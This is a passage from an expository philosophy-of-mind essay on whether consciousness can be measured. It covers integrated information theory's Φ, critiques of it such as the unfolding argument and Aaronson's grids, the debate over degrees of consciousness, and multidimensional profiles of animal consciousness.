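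This rule is also an answer to panpsychism's combination problem. On IIT, if a group of neurons would be a complex on its own but belongs to a larger set with a higher φₛ, only the larger set is conscious, so small minds don't have to merge into a large one. Oddly, this means that a new connection to something outside a system could end that system's consciousness without changing anything inside it.

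The value φₛ determines which systems are conscious, while the amount of consciousness is calculated in the fifth step, from what is inside the complex. Each group of units adds a "distinction", in IIT's terms, if it has a cause and an effect that its smaller parts don't fully account for. A's current state fixes B's next state, which would otherwise have a probability of ½, so it carries 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1 ibit about that state. It also carries 1 ibit about B's last state. The smaller of the two values again counts, so A contributes 1 ibit, and B does too. Together, A and B contribute nothing beyond what each does separately.

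IIT then looks for overlaps among these causes and effects, which it calls relations. The cause and the effect of A's state are both states of B, so they overlap, and the overlap is worth another ibit. B's cause and effect are both states of A, which gives one more. Φ is the sum of all the distinctions and relations:

*Φ = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 ibits*

McQueen, Durham and Müller (2026) also get 4 in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*. They get this value for all four states of the loop, including the one in which both units are off and nothing ever changes.

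### A one-way chain

Now suppose that B copies A but nothing in the pair affects A, which is on or off at random. If A is on now, B will be on next, while A could be either. The probability that both will be on is ½, compared with an average of ¼, so the current state carries ½ × log₂(½ / ¼) = ½ ibit of information about its effect. But one possible cut removes only B's influence on A, and B has none. The probability stays at ½ after this cut, so the loss is ½ × log₂(1) = 0.

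That makes φₛ zero for the pair. Neither unit affects itself, so neither is a complex on its own, and Φ is zero as well. A chain of a million units would also have zero φₛ, because its first unit receives nothing from the rest. A system has nonzero φₛ only if every unit can influence every other, directly or through other units.

### What the numbers look like in larger systems

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* compares two systems of six units. The first is a ring of somewhat unreliable units, each copying the one before it. Its φₛ is 1.74 ibits and its Φ is 7.65 ibits. Adding more units to the ring doesn't change φₛ. The second is a lattice in which the units have many different connections to one another. It has 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations, and its Φ is 11,452 ibits.

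Φ therefore has a rule that gives everyone the same answer, which the units in Kaku's and Hofstadter's proposals lacked. It also has a true zero, so ratios between values of Φ are meaningful. If Φ is the amount of consciousness, the lattice is about 1,500 times as conscious as the ring.

These figures are sensitive to the details of the formulas. The preprint gave the lattice a Φ of 6,747 ibits. In a five-unit example, switching off one unit raised Φ in the preprint but lowered it in the published paper, so even the ranking of the two networks changed. Young theories are often revised like this, but nobody had observed how conscious these networks are, so there was no way to check which figures were closer to the truth.

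The theory does better at explaining two facts about the brain that a simple count of neurons or of their activity would not explain. The cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, yet it doesn't seem to contribute to consciousness. According to IIT, this is because the cerebellum consists of modules with only weak connections between them, so it would split into many small complexes. Consciousness also fades in early deep sleep even though the neurons remain active, possibly because the dense connections within the cortex stop working effectively, which would break up the main complex.

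IIT also has an account of why space feels the way it does. We can pick out spots in a blank visual field, and these spots overlap, touch and contain one another. The distinctions in a grid of connected units overlap in the same pattern. Barrett and colleagues consider this account a notable achievement and say that no other major theory has one. The account requires only the pattern of distinctions and relations, not a value of Φ.

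### Why nobody can calculate Φ for a brain

The size of the calculation is one obstacle. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. If each were simply on or off, its nervous system would have about 8 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a researcher would have to put the worm into every one of them. The number of possible relations grows much faster and can reach 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 for *n* units, which is about nine billion billion for only six units.

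Barrett and colleagues argue that a faster computer wouldn't be enough, because Φ isn't defined for a brain. The formulas need the probability of each next state given the present state alone. But at the scales at which researchers usually model the brain, what happens next also depends on what happened earlier. We can't avoid this by choosing a more convenient scale, because IIT requires a search over all scales, from brain regions down to atoms and from minutes down to microseconds, for the one with the most integrated information. If Φ is undefined at some scales, we can't find that maximum. The formulas also require treating all states as equally likely to begin with, which makes no sense for a quantity like voltage that varies continuously without definite limits.

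So researchers use stand-ins for Φ. The perturbational complexity index is the most successful, and others apply simplified formulas to recordings of brain activity. These are sometimes called approximations to Φ, a term Barrett and colleagues reject because nobody can say how far off they are. Newton's theory of gravity gives an approximation to a rocket's path because we can calculate how far it might be from the path that Einstein's theory predicts. The stand-ins for Φ are more like gross domestic product, which stands in for a country's standard of living with an unknown error. In tests on simple simulated systems, they often move in opposite directions when the same setting changes.

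Angus Leung and colleagues came closer in 2021, when they applied IIT's own formulas to recordings from small groups of electrodes in the brains of flies. The values fell under anesthesia, as the theory predicts. But they had to treat each electrode's signal as a unit that is either on or off, so they calculated Φ for a simple model of a few signals rather than for a fly.

A few researchers have tried something similar with language models. In *Can "consciousness" be observed from large language model (LLM) internal states?*, Jingkai Li (2025) recorded the numbers inside models as they processed a test about other people's beliefs and desires. Li converted these numbers into the states of small networks and applied the formulas of IIT 3.0 and 4.0, but found no statistically significant sign of consciousness.

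According to IIT, though, Φ is a property of the physical machine, not the program it runs, so a high score wouldn't have shown that a model was conscious either. In 2024, Graham Findlay and colleagues applied the theory to a simple computer that perfectly simulated a small network. The computer itself broke up into many small complexes with negligible Φ, whatever the Φ of the network it simulated. If IIT is right, a conventional computer could simulate a human brain neuron by neuron and have almost no consciousness, while a machine with different wiring might have a great deal.

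### The adversarial test

Global neuronal workspace theory is one of IIT's main rivals. Its supporters think that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. IIT's supporters expect the main complex to be toward the back of the brain, where the cortex is more like a lattice. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of both theories agreed in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each. The Cogitate Consortium ran the experiment and published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

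The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with sensors outside the head that detect magnetic fields and, in patients with epilepsy, with electrodes inside the skull. They wanted to know which areas carried information about what a person was seeing, whether activity lasted as long as the image did, and which areas synchronized with each other.

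IIT predicted that activity in the back of the brain would last as long as the image, and the researchers found this. It also predicted lasting synchronization between areas at the back. They didn't find this, which is a difficulty for a theory in which consciousness depends on connections. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, but the second burst was generally missing. The prefrontal cortex carried information about the kind of thing a person was seeing, but not about which way it was facing.

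The experiment tested predictions about where and when brain activity would occur, but didn't measure Φ. Those predictions depend on further assumptions about how the brain is wired. The participants were also awake and looking at clearly visible images throughout, so the experiment didn't compare more and less conscious people. Even if all of IIT's predictions had succeeded, they would have provided little evidence about whether Φ is the amount of consciousness.

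In September 2023, soon after the first results became public, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They complained that the press was presenting it as a leading theory although nobody had tested its central claims. A commentary in *Nature Neuroscience* repeated the charge in 2025, and Tononi and colleagues replied that their critics were assuming that consciousness is a kind of computation. Only a small minority of researchers surveyed in the field fully endorsed the label "pseudoscience". The label seems too strong for a theory whose supporters made predictions in advance and saw one of them fail, but the signatories were right that the identity between consciousness and Φ remains untested.

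### The unfolding argument

Albantakis and colleagues describe three circuits that could each run a tollbooth. Each has three units and opens the gate after counting eight coins, and all three go through equivalent cycles of eight internal states. But their units are connected differently, and in the preprint's calculation one has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and another 3.64. The third has a φₛ of zero as a whole and splits into two minor complexes, because its first unit influences the others but they don't influence it.

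A system without loops can do anything that a system with loops does over a limited time, if it has enough units. We could build ten copies of a circuit and pass the signals from each copy to the next, instead of sending them around the same loop ten times. This is called unfolding. A person and their unfolded copy would give the same answers to every question, including questions about what they were experiencing, but according to IIT the copy as a whole would have no consciousness.

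Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into an objection to IIT in *The unfolding argument* (2019). Scientists infer what people experience from what they say and do. If we trust the unfolded copy's reports as we trust a person's, IIT is false, because the copy reports experiences and has a φₛ of zero. If we don't trust them, no behavior could show that IIT is wrong about the copy, which Doerig and colleagues conclude puts the theory outside science.

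IIT's defenders say that this relies too much on behavior. A device that looked up every answer in an enormous table could also reply just as a person would, but many people who have never heard of IIT doubt that it would be conscious. Scientists can look inside a system as well as talk to it. They can test IIT on people, whose brains are alike and whose reports they have reason to trust, and then apply it to stranger cases, just as astronomers apply laws tested on Earth to distant stars.

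The reply rebuts the claim that IIT is unscientific, since we routinely trust theories about cases we can't check. But an astronomer can see light from the stars, whereas nothing the unfolded copy does could be evidence for or against what IIT implies about it. To accept that implication, we would already have to be confident in the theory, and experiments on people provide little basis for that confidence as long as nobody can calculate Φ for a person.

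### Aaronson's grids

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out on his blog that some very simple systems have enormous Φ. The debate that followed included the case of a flat grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbors. The grid's Φ increases without limit as it gets bigger, so by this measure a large enough grid would be more conscious than any human. It wouldn't have to do anything intelligent, and its gates could all stay off.

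Aaronson thought this refuted the theory. He argued that we learn what "consciousness" means from clear cases, such as that people are conscious and simple grids are not, and that a theory that gets these wrong must be about something else. Tononi accepted the result about the grid but rejected the conclusion. He argued that intuitions about what can be conscious are a poor guide, and gave the example of looking at a blank wall, where a person still experiences a large expanse of space although almost nothing is happening in it. Tononi thinks that grid-like areas of the cortex produce this experience, so he doesn't find it absurd that another grid could have an experience too.

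Tononi is right that common sense can be wrong, and few people would have guessed that the cerebellum contributes so little to consciousness. But doctors have seen patients who lack most of their cerebellum and remain conscious, whereas no observation supports the claim about the grid. That claim depends entirely on the formula, which nobody has tested on a brain.

Pruss (2024) proposed an even simpler case, in which two components with many possible states do nothing but swap states. Under the simplified formula that Aaronson used, two large memory chips that kept exchanging their contents would get a very high score. Pruss allows that the official theory may avoid this, and it seems to. In IIT 4.0, a chip can't count as a single unit unless its own parts are integrated. The two chips would instead break up into millions of separate loops like A and B, each with a Φ of 4 ibits. Millions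 of tiny experiences would be strange, but less strange than one huge experience. This reply doesn't work for the grid, because its gates are connected.

Barrett and colleagues have a different way to make the grid less troubling. They suggest describing a system's consciousness with several numbers, including its average Φ, how much its experience varies over time, and how complex its structure is. An inactive grid would have a very high average Φ, but zero variation over time and close to zero complexity. They think it would experience an empty space without even a sense of time, and that this amounts to very little consciousness however large the grid is.

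That is easier to believe than a grid with a superhuman mind, but if a system can have an enormous Φ and very little consciousness, then Φ isn't the amount of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues accept this, and conclude that the grids undermine only the usefulness of Φ, not the whole of IIT. However, Φ was the part of IIT that mattered to anyone hoping to measure consciousness with a single quantity.

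### What more Φ would feel like

The philosopher Adam Pautz raised a more basic problem in *What is the integrated information theory of consciousness?* (2019). IIT's supporters say that a higher Φ means more consciousness, and Pautz asks what feature of experience this refers to. When physicists say that a higher frequency of sound means a higher pitch, we know what pitch is and can check the claim. It is much less clear what we should look for in an experience to tell whether it involves more consciousness.

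Φ might measure the intensity of an experience, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that average Φ could serve as a precise definition of intensity. But Φ is a sum over distinctions and relations, so a mild, detailed view of a forest could easily have a higher value than a severe toothache, which is very intense but may have a fairly simple structure. Under this definition, we might have to say that the view was more intense than the toothache, and most people would take this as a reason to reject the definition.

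Richness seems a better fit, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes Φ as the amount of "intrinsic content". But the blank wall is a problem here too. According to IIT, the experience of empty space contains a vast number of spots and relations between them, so its Φ may be very high, though most people would call the experience of a blank wall poor and that of a busy street rich. Even if they are wrong, a richer experience doesn't necessarily make someone more conscious.

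Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to much of IIT, agree that it isn't clear what aspect of experience Φ captures. A defender could reply that people may misjudge how much experience they are having, just as they misjudge their own blood pressure. But doctors can explain what high blood pressure is without mentioning the number on the gauge. IIT's supporters would likewise need to explain what it means to have more experience, without defining it as having a higher Φ.

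## Whether one being can be more conscious than another

Several philosophers think there is no such thing as having more consciousness, which may be why nobody has explained what it means. They agree that a dog sees fewer colors than a person and plans less far ahead, but think that if both have a point of view, neither is more conscious than the other. If they are right, Φ can't be an amount of consciousness, and anyone who tries to rank species by how conscious they are is ranking them by something else.

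### The case for all or nothing

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen questioned the scale doctors use, from deep coma to full alertness. They were writing about global states, meaning a creature's overall conscious condition, such as wakefulness, dreaming or sedation. They doubted that we can rank people by how conscious they are, the way we rank them by age or height.

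Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard replied that Bayne, Hohwy and Owen had overlooked the possibility that people can be more or less aware of a particular thing, depending on how degraded their perception of it is. Someone who glimpses a word for a fraction of a second might be less aware of it than someone who reads it on a page. *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard* (Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, 2016) answered that such people differ in what they experience, not in whether they are conscious, and argued that nobody can have more of a point of view than someone else. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (Páleník, 2024) reviews the exchange.

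They would give the same answer about people who are conscious of more things. Someone who watches an orchestra while listening to it is conscious of more than someone who listens with their eyes shut. But being conscious of more things isn't obviously the same as being more conscious, just as a mother of five isn't more of a mother than a mother of one.

Peter Carruthers (2020), in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, applies the all-or-nothing view to individual mental states. He grants that wakefulness and perceptual awareness come in degrees. A patient can be only partly awake as an anesthetic takes effect, and someone may barely make out a shape in the mist. But he thinks it is definitely like something to be half awake or to see a vague shape, and that it makes no sense to talk of partial phenomenal consciousness. William Lycan reaches a similar conclusion in IAI's *Does Consciousness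 Come in Degrees?* (2019). He thinks that perception and awareness of one's own mental states come in degrees, but that there either is something it is like to be in a state or there isn't.

The main strength of this argument is that readers can test it themselves. It is very hard to imagine being in a state that only half feels like something. A faint smell or a dull ache is easy to imagine, but each is a complete experience of something faint or dull.

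### Having mass and having more of it

Andrew Lee calls this the determinacy objection and answers it by comparing consciousness with mass. Everyone is either conscious or not, but it doesn't follow that all conscious beings are equally conscious. A feather has mass just as definitely as a piano does, but the piano has more. Similarly, a drowsy patient may definitely be conscious and still be less conscious than the surgeon.

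Lee (2020), in *Does sentience come in degrees?*, distinguishes coming in degrees from two properties that people confuse with it, continuity and vagueness. A dimmer switch with ten settings can give more or less light, just as a smooth one can, so consciousness could come in degrees even if it increased in jumps. A concept can also be vague without allowing degrees. "Scientist" has borderline cases, as "tall" does, but nobody can be "more scientist" than a colleague in the way that one person can be taller than another.

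Someone who believes consciousness is all or nothing could say that mass is a poor comparison. We know what the piano has more of, because it takes more force to move. If we set aside how vivid, detailed and clear the surgeon's experience is, it is hard to say what the patient has less of. Lee himself was worried about this in 2020, and advised researchers to avoid talk of degrees of sentience until they had a better idea of what it might mean.

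By 2023 Lee was more favorable to the idea that consciousness comes in degrees, but he still doesn't claim to know that it does. In *The Light & the Room*, he writes that being more conscious would mean having more of whatever consciousness is, and that we can't be sure anything has more of it until we know what it is. The comparison with mass therefore shows only that degrees of consciousness are possible.

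There is also a modest reason to think that consciousness comes in degrees. Lee imagines someone removing a person's brain one atom at a time. The person is conscious at the start and not at the end. If there is always a fact about whether the person is conscious, removing some single atom must make the difference. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) denies that there is always such a fact and argues for a gray zone in which consciousness is neither determinately present nor determinately absent. Being in this gray zone isn't the same as having a low degree of consciousness, because a being with even the lowest degree is determinately conscious.

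If consciousness comes in degrees, there is still a last atom whose loss ends it, but this is less mysterious than on the all-or-nothing view. On that view, losing one atom takes the person from being as conscious as anyone to not being conscious at all. With degrees, consciousness may have faded almost to nothing by then, so losing the last atom removes only a trace. Similarly, a braking car stops at a definite moment, but it slows down first.

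### States that are hard to rank

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen also argued from the variety of global states, in what Lee calls the ordering objection. A dreaming person may see a vivid landscape and be terrified of what is in it, but can't answer a question from someone in the bedroom. A lightly sedated patient may answer such a question while perceiving the room only in fragments. The dreamer seems more conscious if vividness matters most, and the patient does if what matters most is being able to use one's experience to speak and act. Since neither answer seems better, the objection goes, global states don't lie on a single scale from less to more conscious.

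Lee replies in *Degrees of Consciousness* that we can't rank every pair of suitcases by size either, but a watermelon is still bigger than a blueberry. Health and athleticism work the same way. There may be no answer to whether a marathon runner is more athletic than a weightlifter, though both are more athletic than someone who gets out of breath on the stairs. So a person who is wide awake could be more conscious than someone nurses can barely rouse, even if the dreamer and the sedated patient can't be ranked.

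How much this reply achieves depends on how many respects there are. Páleník points out that if consciousness varies along a very large number of dimensions, and one being has to be ahead on all of them to be more conscious, we could compare almost nobody. A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose two beings differ in *n* independent respects, and each respect is equally likely to favor either of them. The chance that the same one is ahead every time is

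*2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹*

With three respects, the chance is 1 in 4. With ten it is 1 in 512, and with twenty it is 1 in 524,288. The real chance is probably higher, since someone who falls into a coma loses most of these capacities together. But comparing watermelons with blueberries is easy partly because there are only three dimensions to measure.

We could rank more pairs if we had a rule for weighing one respect against another. Following the philosophers Justin D'Ambrosio and Brian Hedden, Páleník calls such a rule an aggregation function. For boxes, we can multiply length by width by height and rank every box by volume. Nobody has an equally well-justified rule for combining vividness and self-control. If several rules were equally good, we could rank only the pairs on which they all agreed, and if no rule was any good, we couldn't rank anything.

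Lee can also deny that vividness and self-control are the right things to combine. In his metaphor, they belong to the lit room, which can vary in countless ways, whereas the light might vary in only one or two. He warns against treating the size of the room as a degree of consciousness, because a dark room also has a size, so a being with no experience would count as conscious to some degree. If the light is what matters, the dreamer and the sedated patient may be equally conscious, or one may be much more conscious than the other. We can't tell which by comparing how vivid their experiences are, so we need another way to recognize a difference in the light.

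### Three conditions

*Degrees of Consciousness* offers a test for this. Suppose beings can have different amounts of some property D, and let D(x) be the amount that a being x has. D must meet three conditions to be degree of consciousness.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A being is conscious if it has any of the property, and not otherwise | x is conscious if and only if D(x) > 0 |
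| Difference | Beings with different amounts differ in their consciousness | if D(x) ≠ D(y), x and y differ in consciousness |
| Similarity | Other things being equal, beings with closer amounts are more alike in their consciousness | if D(x) < D(y) < D(z), x is more like y than like z |

Wakefulness fails the threshold condition because a dreamer is conscious without being awake. The all-or-nothing side was right that a half-awake patient is definitely conscious. The threshold condition is consistent with this, since any amount above zero is enough for consciousness.

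The difference condition excludes a scale on which every conscious being scores its weight in kilograms and everything else scores zero. This scale correctly gives zero to things that aren't conscious, but someone can gain a kilogram without any change in their consciousness. The condition does allow beings with different experiences to have the same score, since a person looking at a red wall and a person looking at a green one may well be equally conscious.

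The similarity condition requires that the less of the property a being has, the more it resembles something with no consciousness at all. This ensures that the scale runs in the right direction. Suppose we took a correct scale and replaced every amount above zero with one divided by that amount. A barely conscious being with an amount of 0.01 would now score 100, while a fully alert one with an amount of 10 would score 0.1. Zero would still mean no consciousness, and different scores would still go with different kinds of consciousness, but the alert being would now score closer to zero than the barely conscious one.

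The meaning of "alike in consciousness" isn't entirely clear. If it means alike in how things feel, then the number of details in an experience seems to meet the conditions, because every experience has at least one detail and experiences with different numbers of details feel different. A person would then become more conscious by turning from a blank wall to a busy street, which Bayne, Hohwy and Owen deny. If it means alike in whatever makes a being feel anything at all, the number of details may be irrelevant, but we need a theory of consciousness to know. The conditions are therefore most useful once somebody has proposed a theory, because we can then ask whether what the theory identifies with consciousness comes in amounts that meet them.

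### What different theories imply

Atomism, the view that a person's experience consists of many tiny experiences, is the easiest case. D can be the number of these tiny experiences, and a being is conscious if it has at least one. Adding another changes the whole experience a little, and adding a thousand changes it more. So if atomism is true, some beings are almost certainly more conscious than others.

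Escobar's bits of visual awareness are an exception because they break the threshold condition. He thinks many bits must bind together before there is any experience, so a brain with too few has a positive amount of D but no consciousness. He could avoid this by counting only bound bits, but then even the least conscious being possible would have many of them. This is a little odd but not incoherent, since a dimmer switch can also click on at a setting well above the faintest light one could imagine.

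Other theorists think that to be conscious is to be aware in a special way. According to higher-order theories, for example, a mental state is conscious when its owner is aware of being in it. If this awareness can be stronger or weaker, its strength seems a good candidate for D. Lycan's article also supplies the threshold condition, since he holds that there is something it is like to be in a mental state whenever its owner is aware of it to any degree. He takes this to show that phenomenal consciousness is all or nothing. But having mass is also all or nothing, even though mass comes in degrees, and Lycan's claim is what we would expect if phenomenal consciousness came in the same degrees as the awareness that produces it.

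Bayne, Hohwy and Owen could reply that what seems like weak awareness is only awareness of something indistinct. A person with good eyesight looking at fog and a nearsighted person looking at a clear street might both see gray blurs, and neither has to be less conscious for that reason. Lee makes a similar point about Impressionist paintings, which show their subjects imprecisely even though each brushstroke is definite. Someone who believes in graded awareness therefore has to find cases in which two people experience the same thing but one experiences it to a lesser degree, and it isn't obvious that anyone has found one.

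Even if awareness of each state comes in degrees, we still need a rule for combining those degrees into one figure for the whole person. Suppose Ann is aware of one pain at strength 9, and Ben is aware of a sound, a smell and an itch at strength 4 each. Ben is more conscious if we add the strengths, with 12 against 9, but Ann is if we take only the strongest. Both rules give zero to someone who is aware of nothing, so the threshold condition doesn't help us choose between them.

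Global workspace theory says that the brain broadcasts conscious information to systems such as those for memory, reasoning and speech. The theory is compatible with consciousness either having degrees or not having them. Carruthers accepts a version of it, and says that in humans brain activity either reaches the threshold for "global ignition" or doesn't. If a broadcast is either on or off, D has only the values 0 and 1, and no conscious being is more conscious than another. The workspace may still hold more at some times than at others, but that is a difference in its contents rather than in D.

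On another version, consciousness depends on how widely and for how long the brain shares information. Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to fame, which comes in degrees. If D is the reach of the broadcast, a creature whose brain shares information among ten systems could be more conscious than one whose brain shares it among five. It is hard to say where zero falls on this scale. A word flashed too briefly to be noticed can still affect what a person does next, so it has presumably reached some systems without becoming conscious. Defenders must either say how much reach consciousness requires or accept a gray zone.

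Sudden ignition doesn't settle which version is right. An engine either starts or doesn't, but it can then run fast or slowly. Evidence that consciousness has no degrees would have to show that every broadcast begins abruptly and is then as strong and as wide as any other.

Carruthers recognizes that the systems that receive broadcasts in a monkey or a bee resemble ours to varying extents and in different respects. Because he has ruled out degrees of consciousness, he concludes that there is no fact about whether these animals are phenomenally conscious, whereas someone who accepted degrees might conclude that they are conscious to varying extents. He extends his conclusion to infants and young children, and says that the lack of a fact doesn't matter in the slightest, because once we know everything about how a mind perceives and thinks, there is nothing more to learn about it. A reader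 who is more confident that toddlers are conscious than that consciousness is all or nothing can instead conclude that, if the workspace theory is correct and toddlers' workspaces resemble ours only partly, a partial resemblance must be enough for consciousness.

Integrated information theory also implies that consciousness comes in degrees, because only systems with some Φ are conscious and some have more Φ than others. Pautz objects that nobody has said what more Φ would feel like, which amounts to doubting whether Φ meets the difference and similarity conditions.

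Two people could agree about what "more conscious" means and still disagree about whether a dog is more conscious than a bee, because they accept different theories. Lee's claim that most theories imply degrees of consciousness is some evidence that consciousness comes in degrees, but it would be a mistake to settle the question by counting theories, since they are rivals and at most a few can be true.

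Philosophers have cited Lee's paper more often than they have argued with it. Páleník's review comes closest to a reply. She notes that anyone who believes in dimensions of consciousness has to assume that some changes in experience are changes in consciousness itself. People who reject this assumption can say that perception, attention, thought and memory vary while consciousness doesn't. This seems to be the best way to defend the all-or-nothing view against Lee, but it is awkward to combine with a theory that identifies consciousness with a kind of awareness or broadcasting that varies.

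### What grammar can show

Some critics of the idea that consciousness comes in degrees object on linguistic grounds that "conscious", in the sense that there is something it is like to be a creature, never takes words such as "more" or "slightly". For example, "There is more something it is like to be a dog than a bee" is barely grammatical.

Lee and Mankowitz disagree. They argue that "conscious" is sometimes what linguists call a minimal-standard gradable adjective, like "dirty". If one plate is dirtier than another, it is dirty, because any dirt is enough. "Tall" is different, since one child can be taller than another while both are short. If "conscious" works like "dirty", then anything more conscious than something else is conscious, however slightly. This fits Lee's threshold condition exactly. It also explains why someone who is "barely conscious" is conscious, as Carruthers insists,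 without supporting his conclusion that there are no degrees.

If they are right, they also have to explain why other competent speakers find "more conscious" confused. They distinguish two interpretations of "phenomenal consciousness" and address the oddity of sentences about what it is like. In terms of Lee's light and room, critics may find "more conscious" meaningless because they are thinking of the room, or how an experience feels, while scientists find it sensible because they are thinking of the light.

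The grammar of "more conscious" is a reason to think the phrase makes sense, but it isn't evidence that anything is more conscious than anything else. People in the seventeenth century understood the claim that one witch was more powerful than another, though no witch had magical powers. Bad grammar wouldn't show that there are no degrees, either. We don't say that a car is "more moving" than a bicycle, but motion comes in degrees, which physicists measure as speed.

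### From an order to a unit

Even if we find a property that meets all three conditions, those conditions alone don't justify saying that one being is a certain number of times as conscious as another. Suppose that the property gives a bee 1, a mouse 4 and a dog 6, so that the dog has six times the bee's score. We could square all the numbers, as we could with the hardness of minerals, to get 1, 16 and 36, and the dog would then have thirty-six times the bee's score. Zero is still zero, so the new scale meets the threshold condition. It also meets the other conditions, because different amounts are still different and the animals are still in the same order.

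The relative sizes of the steps change as well. The mouse is 2 from the dog and 3 from the bee on the original scale, but 20 from the dog and 15 from the bee on the squared scale, so it is now closer to the bee. Nothing in the conditions favors one scale over the other. They give us an order with a true zero, perhaps with some pairs unranked, but a ratio scale also needs equal steps.

We could choose between the scales if we knew whether the mouse's consciousness is more like the bee's or the dog's. Psychologists have asked people to make this kind of comparison with three shades of gray, all of which a person can see. Nobody has experienced being a bee, a mouse and a dog, so nobody can compare their consciousness in the same way.

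A theory might also provide a unit. Atomists could count tiny experiences, if they had reason to think they were all the same size. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on how widely the brain shares information could count the systems that receive it. But to conclude that a being with ten such systems is twice as conscious as a being with five, we would have to assume that each system adds the same amount of consciousness. Fechner made the same kind of assumption when he treated every just noticeable difference as an equal step in sensation.

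## Several dimensions in place of one scale

Some philosophers and scientists want to give each conscious being or state a profile, with a separate rating for each of several dimensions along which consciousness can vary. In the same way, a doctor's notes might list a patient's blood pressure, cholesterol and eyesight without giving an overall score for health. We could then say that a dog's experience of smell is richer than ours without finding a unit of consciousness or deciding which of us is more conscious.

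### Human global states

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen rejected a single scale for global states and suggested that several dimensions might replace it. As Páleník explains, they think these states differ in which contents can enter consciousness and in what a person can use those contents for. Each of these may be a family of several dimensions. For example, a sedated person may perceive only fragments of their surroundings, while someone who is wide awake can experience whole objects and spoken sentences, describe that experience and act on it deliberately.

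In Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016), Hohwy applies this to severe brain injuries. He would ask whether a patient is conscious of their family's voices at the bedside or only of unintelligible noises, rather than how conscious the patient is. Suppose one patient recognizes the voices but can't respond, and another hears only noise but turns toward it. The first has richer contents, while the second can do more with what they hear. A single score would hide this difference, which the families would surely want to know about.

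Psychedelic drugs also seem to raise some dimensions of consciousness while lowering others. Bayne and Olivia Carter argued in 2018 that perception and imagination become more vivid while attention and self-control get worse. This makes the psychedelic state as hard to rank against normal waking as dreaming is against sedation.

Doctors can already use something like a profile. In 2017 Claire Sergent and colleagues recorded patients' electrical brain activity during eight tasks that required no movement, such as hearing their own name. The combined results helped distinguish patients in a vegetative state from those who were minimally conscious, and provided a profile of each patient's remaining abilities. Páleník points out that it isn't clear whether all these abilities correspond to differences in experience.

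### Five dimensions for animals

*Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) extends the idea to other species. It proposes five dimensions and lists behavior that could be evidence about each.

| Dimension | What varies | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail an animal experiences in a given sense | It tells very similar stimuli apart |
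| Evaluative richness | How finely it experiences things as good or bad | It weighs one need against another |
| Unity | Whether it has a single perspective at any one time | It can use one eye to do what it learned with the other |
| Temporality | Whether its experience forms a continuous stream and extends to the past and future | It remembers what happened, where and when |
| Selfhood | How aware it is of itself as distinct from the world | It recognizes a mark on its body in a mirror |

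In one experiment on evaluative richness, rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber. They tolerated lower temperatures for sweeter solutions, so they must have had some way of comparing sweetness with cold. Hermit crabs and iguanas make similar trade-offs, but nobody has yet compared how sophisticated these choices are across species.

Pigeons show how complicated unity can be. A pigeon that learns a task with one eye can perform it with the other when the stimulus is in the lower front part of its view, but nearly all pigeons fail when the stimulus is higher up or to the side. Birds also lack a corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that connects the two halves of a mammal's brain. Birch and colleagues leave open the possibility that every bird is a pair of conscious subjects.

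Evidence on temporality includes an experiment in which California scrub-jays learned that they always got breakfast in one room and never in another. When the jays later had food to store, they put it in the room without breakfast. This looks like planning, although critics dispute some of the evidence that birds plan ahead.

Passing the mirror test is evidence of only one grade of selfhood, awareness of one's body as a lasting object. A simpler grade is the ability to tell one's own movements from outside events, which any animal that moves around needs. Humans also have a more sophisticated grade, awareness of themselves as the subject of a stream of experiences. Chimpanzees, bottlenose dolphins, Asian elephants and magpies have reportedly passed the mirror test. The cleaner wrasse, a small fish, reportedly passed too, scraping its throat after seeing a colored mark there in a mirror,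 but this result is controversial.

Birch and colleagues drew profiles of elephants, the crow family, and octopuses and their relatives, but called them conjectures. An octopus is color-blind, but its suckers have chemical sensors that may let it taste what it touches. Its arms work partly independently of its brain, which suggests that its experience is not very unified, and there is no compelling evidence that it recognizes itself. A crow has excellent color vision, and its relatives are among the best animal planners, but its brain is less connected than a mammal's. An elephant probably experiences smell much more richly than we do and sees in less detail. It has a corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of its brain, and it may recognize itself in a mirror. So the octopus might come first for touch, the crow for vision and the elephant for unity. Birch and colleagues conclude that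 no single scale could capture these differences.

### When profiles still give a ranking

Suppose that we could score two animals on vision and unity.

| | Vision | Unity | Total with equal weights | Total with unity counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 11 | 17 |

A is ahead if both dimensions matter equally, and B is ahead if unity matters twice as much. If *w* is the weight of unity relative to vision, A leads when

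*8 + 4w > 5 + 6w*

which means when *w* is less than 1.5. Nothing we could observe about the animals would tell us whether the right weight is above or below this.

Even if we agree to weigh the dimensions equally, the totals mean little unless each dimension has its own unit. If the unity scores give only an order, we can square them without losing any information. They become 16 and 36, and B now leads 41 to 24. Parts of the profile might have a unit. Visual acuity, for example, could be the number of just noticeable differences an animal can detect, a count like Fechner's. But nobody has a comparable unit for selfhood, and Birch and colleagues say we can't yet construct numerical measures of all five dimensions.

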